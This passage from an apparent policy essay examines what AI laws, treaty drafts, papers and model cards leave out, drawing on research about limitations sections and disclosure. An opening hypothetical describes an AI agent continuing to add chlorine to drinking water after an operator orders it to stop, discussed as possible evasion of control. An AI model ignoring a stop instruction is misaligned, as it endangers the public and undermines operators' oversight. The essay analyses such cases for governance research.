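The harm exceeds the 50-person threshold, happens in a single incident and results from the model's actions. But the agent doesn't help with a weapon, attack a computer or evade anyone's control. It acts without supervision, but an honest mistake isn't murder or assault. A careless human operator might be charged with involuntary manslaughter, which SB 53 doesn't list. The risk of such an accident is therefore not "catastrophic" under the law, and the developer's framework doesn't have to address it. If the agent kept adding chlorine after an operator told it to stop, that might count as evading control.

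Other laws apply. US drinking-water rules require the water company to limit chlorine, and victims can sue. In Europe, AI that acts as a safety component in the water supply is a high-risk system, so its provider would have to judge the residual risk before selling it. But California's SB 53 imposes no duty on the developer regarding this risk, although the developer is best placed to correct the model for every plant that uses it.

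### Three proposals

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and the British government each called for international rules on advanced AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, is a year older and far more detailed.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. They explicitly leave open how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which they want society to decide.

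OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a better predictor creates the intelligence, while other methods mostly harness it. If so, a limit on perplexity would miss improvements in those other methods. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do if one has better tools or more time to reason. OpenAI could easily declare this substantial gap in its proposed measure.

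Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can control AI and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The announcement doesn't mention any exclusions, so it's unclear whether the compact would cover military AI or what would happen in countries outside the G20. This is excusable in an opening bid, and the government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute has been more candid about residual risk, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful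 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology could get exceptions. The drafters admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

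A reader can also estimate from their figures how quickly the exclusion of small runs could become dangerous. They cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today (3^4.2 ≈ 100). This is why they would also restrict research on better algorithms, a restriction they call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

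| Question | OpenAI | Manchester Compact | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is left out? | How far AI should exceed people; other gaps undeclared | Nothing stated | Small training runs, most use of existing models, and approved applications |
| Why? | Society should decide | No reason given | They seem safe or useful, or are too hard to police |
| How large is it? | No estimate | No estimate | Computing limits, but no probability of harm |
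| Who has it instead? | "Society" | Nobody named | A technical body that can revise the limits |
| Who accepts it? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The United States and China, through a joint council |
| What would reopen it? | Conditions for loosening limits, none for tightening them | Nothing stated | New evidence of danger |

The draft treaty has the best answer to the last question. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Both countries have a veto, so either could undo a tighter limit.

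The draft's exclusion of controls on how models are used already looks out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They write that models able to substantially automate that research would require controls on use as well. METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly doubled the pace of progress, which suggests that such models are close, if they don't already exist.

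### The case for narrow scope

A broad bill may not pass, which gives drafters a practical reason to leave things out. California seems to be an example, though it mainly shows that weaker duties helped. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and SB 53 requires neither. Both bills were limited to very large models, and Newsom had objected that this focus could give the public a false sense of security. Legislators also widened part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives a threshold of more than 100 deaths, while the final law counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

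MIRI's drafters have taken the opposite risk by proposing a broad treaty, which would protect nobody if no country signed it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised against smaller first steps because the danger might not become much clearer in time. In the later paper, they include a staged plan and accept that the political will for the full treaty doesn't exist.

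Legal certainty is a better argument for having a numerical threshold than for choosing any particular number. A developer can count its computing operations and know whether a law applies. But a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk, and far above the level MIRI would ban. A fixed threshold also excludes increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model at California's threshold a year later with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not apply.

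In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed". The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. A scheduled review is weaker than an automatic trigger but much better than no provision for review.

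Jurisdiction is the strongest argument for exclusions in AI laws, because some exclusions only acknowledge existing limits on the drafters' power. California has little power to regulate the federal government, and the EU treaties reserve national security for the member states. Such exclusions remove little protection that the drafters could have provided, though the governments that do have the power may not use it.

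### Whether other laws fill the gaps

Other California rules cover several gaps in SB 53, although critics say that an exempted field stays unregulated. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that now requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. SB 53 requires a single incident, and a chatbot could contribute to 200 deaths in a year without causing one. State rules that apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools took effect on 1 October 2025, so applicants who get an unfair answer have some protection. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, noted that other states were considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

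These laws show that a narrow statute can be one part of a wider system. They don't show that declaring an exclusion leads others to address what was excluded, because the hiring rules and the chatbot bill were under way before Newsom signed SB 53. Both also address harms with identifiable victims, who can complain to a legislator.

The EU's AI Act may not cover powerful models that a company keeps for itself. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes the use of such models. But European regulators have no automatic right to see these summaries.

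Gaps in arms control agreements can last for decades. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because inspectors would have struggled to detect them. This exception probably made the treaty possible, and the United States and the Soviet Union then used it heavily, moving their tests underground. In 1974 they agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but the cap didn't enter into force until 1990.

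An accident or attack can make a government reconsider sooner what a law leaves out. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, but as drafted it doesn't cover government services generally. In November 2026 attackers, probably using AI tools, hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The government then promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. This response was quick by the standards of nuclear treaties, but a review wouldn't require any department to improve its defences.

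## Counts of documents and research papers

SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks, and only three got more than 10% for justifying their exclusions, but twelve documents from one industry can't show what most authors do. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of documents give a better idea of how often people state limits, and a few also track what happens to the gaps that authors name. Nearly all of these surveys count limitations rather than non-goals, presumably because non-goals are harder to recognise. A reader can see that a method was tested only in English, but not whether its authors meant it to cover Hindi.

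### Limits in research papers

Doctors use published studies to choose treatments, so an unstated limitation can hurt patients. Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, had pairs of reviewers read 300 papers published in 30 medical journals in 2007. The reviewers found no stated limitations in 27% of the papers and a median of three in the rest. Only 5% mentioned a limitation in the abstract, the part busy readers are most likely to see.

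Of the 219 papers that stated limitations, 84% didn't temper their conclusions to reflect them. Papers with industry support stated about 0.65 fewer limitations on average than other papers, after adjustment for the type, size and quality of the study and the journal.

Later figures are higher. In *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find sentences that state limitations. The model found at least one in 90.4% of 11,988 reports of clinical trials from 2011 to 2020. Authors may have become more candid, but the two studies also used different methods. Lan and colleagues looked only at trials, and they counted a paper if the model flagged a single sentence. In testing, about a quarter of the sentences the model flagged didn't state limitations. The choice of method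 can change the result greatly, since an earlier keyword search found limitations in only 17% of papers.

A rule can quickly change how many papers include a limitations section. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, made the section compulsory from late 2022. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 papers from the two conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% had a limitations section before the rule, 97.8% had one at the first conference under it, and all had one by EMNLP 2025. Internet engineers responded similarly to the rule on security sections in RFCs.

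The content of these sections changed more slowly. The average section covered fewer than two kinds of limitation in 2020 and about three in 2025. The median length in 2025 was 139 words. Limits of scope, the category closest to an exclusion, grew the most, from about 30% of sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Authors write, for example, that they tested only small models and that their findings may not hold for larger ones.

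One possible explanation is that authors who must admit a limitation choose one that is true of most papers and does them little harm. But large language models spread through the field in the same years, and few university groups can afford to test the biggest ones. Papers written entirely by authors at large companies mentioned limits of scope somewhat less often (57%) than papers with no such authors (64%). Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of the rule from other changes.

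Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors write after a limitation. When the next passage isn't another limitation, it suggests future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the passages came in random order. They call this a "soft landing", though they can't tell whether authors do it on purpose. In 90 papers from 2025, the section contained no explicit limitation. Some of these authors wrote only that a topic "remains an area for future exploration", without admitting that they had left it out.

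### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required every paper to discuss the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the conference gave authors little official guidance on how to do this.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. About 10% of authors opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for theoretical work. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The median statement was 138 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337.

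Authors used synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is weak evidence that they played down harms, because "no negative effects" and "serious negative effects" count the same.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year and introduced a checklist on which authors report whether they discussed potential negative effects. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist for being long and tedious and for not reaching a paper's readers. Not reaching readers is a serious fault if the purpose is to divide up the work, because people can't work on gaps they don't know about.

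### Model cards

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's uses and limits. Hugging Face encourages developers to publish one with each model, but nobody peer-reviews the cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that the site hosted 74,970 models in October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. Of the cards, 17.4% had a section on limitations (about 7% of all the models), while 74.3% described how the developers had trained the model.

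Exclusions were even rarer. Only 8.1% of the cards' sections on uses mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses.

Sections on limitations are more common among popular models. Of the 100 most downloaded, 39% had one, so a typical user is more likely to see one than the overall average suggests. But 89% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer protects the developer without telling the user what might go wrong.

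Newer figures show little improvement. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract information about 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found limitations for 16.7% of them and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. These shares are probably too low, because the program found no intended uses for any model, although Liang and colleagues had found many cards that describe them.

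Smaller samples give much higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 cards include out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had a section on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The second figure includes cards that covered only one of those four subjects, and neither sample represents the thousands of obscure models on the site.

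| Documents | Share that state limitations | Was it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical papers, 2007 (ter Riet and colleagues) | 73% | Varied by journal |
| Clinical trials, 2011–2020 (Lan and colleagues) | 90% | Reporting guidelines recommend it |
| Language-technology papers before the rule (Thaeprasit and colleagues) | Under 10%, in a separate section | No |
| The same conferences under the rule | 98–100%, in a separate section | Yes |
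| Model cards, 2022 (Liang and colleagues) | 17% | No |
| Models with over 100 downloads, 2026 (Erfan and colleagues) | 17% | No |

### Whether later papers fill the gaps

Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, come closest to a large-scale test of whether other researchers take up problems authors leave open. They used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions for future work from 23,113 papers on language technology. They then searched for later papers that cited the original or resembled the suggestion, and had the model judge from each abstract whether the paper carried out the suggestion.

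By this measure, later papers at least partly addressed 50% of the suggestions, half of them within about two years. In 93% of these cases, the later paper shared no authors with the original. The rate was highest for suggestions to apply a method (66%) and lowest for suggestions to fix a limitation (45%), which were the most common kind.

The 50% figure is rough. Two people checked 200 of the model's judgements and often disagreed. In 50 borderline cases, one thought later papers had addressed none of the suggestions and the other thought they had addressed 46%. Correcting for the errors the stricter checker found reduces the overall figure to about 37%.

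About 3% of the follow-ups came six to ten years after the original paper, but 18% came more than ten years after. If the suggestions had inspired the later work, follow-ups should have become rarer over time. The very late matches seem more likely to reflect wrong dates or researchers who arrived at the same topic on their own.

In *How the Future Works at SOUPS* (2024), Suray, Klemmer and colleagues found 129 suggestions for future work in the 27 papers from a 2019 conference on usable privacy and security, then checked 978 later publications that cited those papers. Only seven of those publications carried out any of the suggestions, covering eight of the 129 (6%). Many others dealt with the same subjects but didn't mention the suggestions.

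The two studies cover different fields, but much of the gap between 50% and 6% probably comes from differences in what they measured. Boriceanu and colleagues asked whether anyone later worked on the problem. Suray and colleagues counted only papers that cited the original. A citation is better evidence that the suggestion had some influence, but this count misses anyone who used the idea without citing its source. Suray and colleagues also found many of the suggestions too broad or ambiguous to act on.

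Neither study compared these problems with similar ones that nobody had mentioned. Language technology grew so quickly that researchers might have reached half of any list of open problems. Suggestions for future work also differ from non-goals because many authors intend to do the work themselves, though few seem to do it. Only 5% of the follow-ups that Boriceanu and colleagues found shared an author with the original paper, though their method of matching names probably missed some.

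### What AI safety researchers publish on

Other researchers have counted papers to find what is missing from the research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from the titles and abstracts, and to sort them into eight categories. They also searched all 9,439 papers for words linked to high-risk uses, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hiring". When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a share of it.

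Company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on the high-risk areas, which include medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies published 8.

These percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, including work unrelated to safety. Safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, so the percentages don't mean that companies neglect safety in general. The keyword search is also crude. A study of unfair answers about job applicants would count only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hiring" or "recruiting". The heading that covers those words, along with advertising and marketing, has 5 company papers and 16 university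 papers.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts research agendas instead of papers. It lists 13 problems that one school of thought considers central to AI alignment and gives the number of agendas that could help with each. Twenty-nine could help with the problem that goals learned in training may fail in new situations, and 24 with the difficulty of specifying human values. Only 6 address corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One addresses the worry that any action powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI. None addresses the related worry that a plan for preventing a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

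Arb Research's review counts each agenda equally, whatever its size. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on one of them, the routine adjustment of models' behaviour after their initial training, while others have only a handful of researchers. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They call their list of problems "noncanonical", so another school of thought would have drawn up a different one.

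The review also excludes some areas, including policy, misuse and security. For example, it lists four agendas for making sure that the development of powerful AI is fair and doesn't concentrate power, but much of the work on that problem is on policy, so the review would miss most of what Longview's grants on power concentration pay for.

Low counts like these don't show that a topic was neglected because someone excluded it. Strauss and colleagues didn't record whether the companies had declared any topic a non-goal, and their data end the month before Google DeepMind published its plan. A problem may have no agendas because nobody knows how to start on it. Companies may also work on a topic without publishing. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

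### A before-and-after study

Comparing declared with undeclared gaps would be more informative than these counts. Liang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with model cards. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, then compared those models' weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The result is inconclusive, and downloads don't show whether users paid attention to the stated limits, but the design is worth copying.

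For AI safety, researchers would first record the date on which a group publicly excluded each problem. They would then match it with a similar problem that no group had excluded, taken from a list that someone else had compiled, such as the examples of possible systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The two problems should have attracted similar numbers of papers in earlier years, and those numbers should have been growing at a similar rate. Here is an invented result for one pair:

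| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared gap, by the declaring group | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Declared gap, by everyone else | 6 | 20 | +14 |
| Undeclared gap, by the same group | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Undeclared gap, by everyone else | 6 | 14 | +8 |

Papers on the declared gap rose from 10 a year to 21, but papers on the undeclared gap also rose, from 10 to 18. The declaration therefore accounts for at most 3 of the 11 extra papers. Counting only the total would hide two opposite effects. The declaring group published 3 fewer papers, as the licensing view predicts, and other groups published 6 more than they otherwise would have (14 − 8), as the division-of-work view predicts.

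A group may stop working on a problem a year before it says so, and then the declaration only reports a decision already made. If researchers leave the undeclared problem to work on the declared one, comparing the paper counts for the two problems exaggerates the benefit, because each move lowers one count and raises the other. Grants and job advertisements would help show work that never leads to a paper.

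The biggest obstacle is the small number of cases. If 40% of undeclared gaps attract new work within three years, researchers would need about 385 gaps of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among declared ones. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 40 of each. The earlier table of exclusions by AI safety groups and funders has nine rows, so a study of that field could detect only a very large effect.

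Language technology has far more cases, and the 2022 rule also helps because authors didn't choose when to start declaring limits. But the rule took effect just as large language models were transforming the field, so any change in later work would be hard to interpret. Funders could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of the topics they exclude, adding a reason and a referral to each, and then checking which of all the excluded topics researchers take up elsewhere. The joint call on AI agents has only ten exclusions, so several funders would have to pool their lists.

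## Experiments on how people respond to omissions and disclosures

Psychologists and economists have run controlled experiments on how readers interpret a gap and whether admitting one changes how its author behaves, neither of which can be learned from counting papers. Most participants were students, and most tasks were unrelated to AI, such as working out why a car won't start or guessing the value of a jar of coins.

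### Causes missing from a list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches, for a car that fails to start. One group saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) plus a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused.

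Students who saw the full tree gave a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 7.8% to the catch-all. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have given the catch-all 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Actual share | Part of the missing probability that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
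| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students gave most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The instructions included a warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which is roughly equivalent to a general disclaimer, but it didn't help much. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If readers of risk reports respond the same way, listing three dangers instead of six could make a model look safer.

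The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability to the catch-all as did students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still gave the catch-all less than half the probability it should have received.

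Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of causes they can't see. They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a faulty starter under "battery". Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The study varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. The main problem was that people didn't think of the missing causes. Unclear categories also contributed to the effect, but credibility explained none of it.

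How authors should write declarations depends on why readers overlook missing items. A warning that the list is incomplete might be enough if readers trust the list too much, but if the missing items just don't occur to them, someone has to name those items.

Asking readers to think of the missing items themselves may not work either. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a 2000 paper on experts and laymen, reports that people who came up with more causes gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. They found it hard to think of many causes and took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. People who knew the subject well relied on the causes they had recalled rather than the difficulty. They made smaller errors but didn't fully correct for the omissions.

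### Naming what the catch-all contains

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind, so "unpacking" a category into its parts raises its judged probability. In their model, the judged probability of a hypothesis H as opposed to an alternative A is

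P = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description calls to mind. Suppose a reader of the invented chatbot plan wonders whether the product's next serious harm will be a poisoning or something else. "Poisoning" has a support of 6 and "some other harm" has 2, so the reader gives other harms 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The company then replaces "some other harm" with unfair hiring answers, bad medical advice and misuse of a stolen copy, with supports of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Together they have 4, and the reader now gives them 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, although nothing about the chatbot has changed.

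Doctors respond in the same way. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. The other half, whose list also included appendicitis and two other conditions, gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%. They put the chance of gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

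Naming possibilities also changed what people said they would do. The researchers told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years. When the description gave sinusitis as the only example of a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Some students may have taken the longer list as a hint, though Redelmeier and colleagues argue that hints can't explain all their results.

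A company that wants readers to allow for what its plan leaves out should therefore name the exclusions. Readers will probably give too little weight to a general statement such as "This plan does not cover every risk", as people did with the catch-all branch on the fault tree. A specific statement should work better, such as "We have not tested answers about job applicants, medical advice or requests in Hindi".

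Naming a risk also has drawbacks. In Tel Aviv, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors about a heart attack patient with four possible outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one outcome. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. A proposal that names only one excluded risk may similarly make that risk look more likely than it is, so it helps to describe several risks in similar detail and estimate the size of each.

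If a company lists three exclusions but omits a fourth, the fault-tree results suggest that readers will overlook the fourth. Authors may also have reasons to stay vague. Slovic and colleagues recall that leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew public attention to some remote risks of their work and quickly regretted it. People praised them at first, then vilified them as the imagined scenarios became more frightening.

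The model behind the advice implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. This is a bigger problem for the formula than for the advice to name exclusions.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when bad advice would pay better than good advice. Admitting a conflict resembles declaring a non-goal, in that someone who knows more than the audience admits a weakness and leaves the audience to allow for it. Company risk reports are a closer match to the adviser's situation, since the company is estimating the danger of a product it wants to sell.

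*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosure with 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw six jars of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds each and earned more for accurate guesses of their value. The rest were advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators read about this conflict of interest in a bold note under the adviser's suggestion.

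| Average | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the suggestions. Estimators became somewhat more sceptical, but not enough to offset this. The suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between the suggestion and the guess widened by only about $2.50.

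The harm to estimators is less certain than the change in the advisers. The jars were worth $18.16 on average and people tended to guess low, so the most inflated advice brought the average guess almost exactly to the right value. But individual guesses varied so much that estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors. They also earned less, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

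The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt that the warning made bias fair. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found some evidence for both motives. In their main experiment, people estimated house prices in Pittsburgh, and those who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest again earned less. In a separate test, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict beforehand. Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates.

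Having a reputation to protect may not stop advisers from giving biased advice once their conflict of interest is disclosed. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had 72 people play a game over many rounds in which clients rated advisers with stars and used the ratings to choose between them. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if the client chose a particular jar. The advice showed no systematic bias when clients didn't know about the bonus, but when they did, advisers favoured the jar that earned it, in a way clients found hard to detect. The result is worrying for companies that rely on their reputation for candour, though it comes from only three sessions with disclosure and three without.

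Another experiment, in Cain's doctoral dissertation, suggests that even a precise warning may not make listeners discount a biased estimate enough. He and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that whoever suggested the number wanted a high answer, and others that the person wanted a low one. The rest got a vague warning or heard that the number was random. The suggested number strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Saying how an estimate might be biased therefore probably helps readers less than giving them a second estimate from someone else.

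### When disclosure improves behaviour

In these experiments the advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) showed that this changes the effect of disclosure. Its advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. Advisers earned the most if the other person's guess was at least 100 too high. When the conflict was unavoidable, in a test with 97 pairs, disclosure backfired as before. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose the conflict, and by 29 when they didn't.

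The researchers then let 101 other advisers choose between this scheme and one that paid for accuracy. When their choice stayed secret, 63% accepted the conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, only 33% did, and the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62. The share of people who guessed within ten dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%.

In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted a conflict of interest if it stayed secret, 16% if they had to disclose it, and 23% if disclosure was optional. Disclosure theory assumes that audiences notice silence, and in the optional condition the researchers ensured this by telling the people being advised when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

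For AI proposals, the effect of disclosure may likewise depend on whether the developer can close the gap. A company that has to list every test it skipped might run the cheap ones so that it has less to admit. It can't do this for a risk that nobody knows how to treat, so the earlier, less encouraging results seem more relevant there. A standard form with a space for each answer would also make omissions easier to notice than they are in free-form reports.

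Professional norms can also reverse the effect of disclosure on bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure increased bias when research participants played financial advisers but reduced it when they played medical advisers. She attributes this to disclosure reminding people of what others expect in that setting. Among real financial and medical advisers, whose professions tell them to put clients first, disclosure typically reduced bias.

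### How large is moral licensing?

The fear that declarations license neglect draws heavily on research on moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people more willing to behave badly later. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who had been able to show they weren't prejudiced were then more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes.

Researchers usually measure moral licensing with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a d of 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who had done a good deed would then behave worse than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral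 licensing*, estimated a d of 0.32.

Both figures are probably too high. Blanken and colleagues combined studies that averaged about 81 participants. With 40 people in each group, a study would detect an effect of 0.31 less than 30% of the time, so the literature should contain many null results. Blanken and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that some null results were never published.

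Kuper and Bott's 2019 paper, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected the estimated effect for publication bias using two methods. One, which extrapolates from small studies to an imaginary study with no sampling error, gave an effect size (d) of −0.05, which is practically zero. The other, which estimates how often disappointing results go unpublished, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott also note that several large replications found no effect or a much smaller one than the original studies.

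Moral licensing may be stronger in public, which is relevant here because a published declaration is a public act. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. Before correction for publication bias, the effect size was 0.65 when other people were watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After correction, moderate evidence remained for licensing in front of others.

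But licensing may not extend to ignoring a declared gap. Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, reports a reliable effect (0.25) only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad, such as cheating. Ignoring a gap is closer to failing to do something good. Good deeds can also lead people to act consistently with them. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists findings that good deeds requiring little sacrifice tend to license and those requiring more tend to encourage consistency, but she warns that the pattern is "not well-understood". If the pattern holds, a sentence of boilerplate is more likely to license neglect than an admission that loses the company a sale is.

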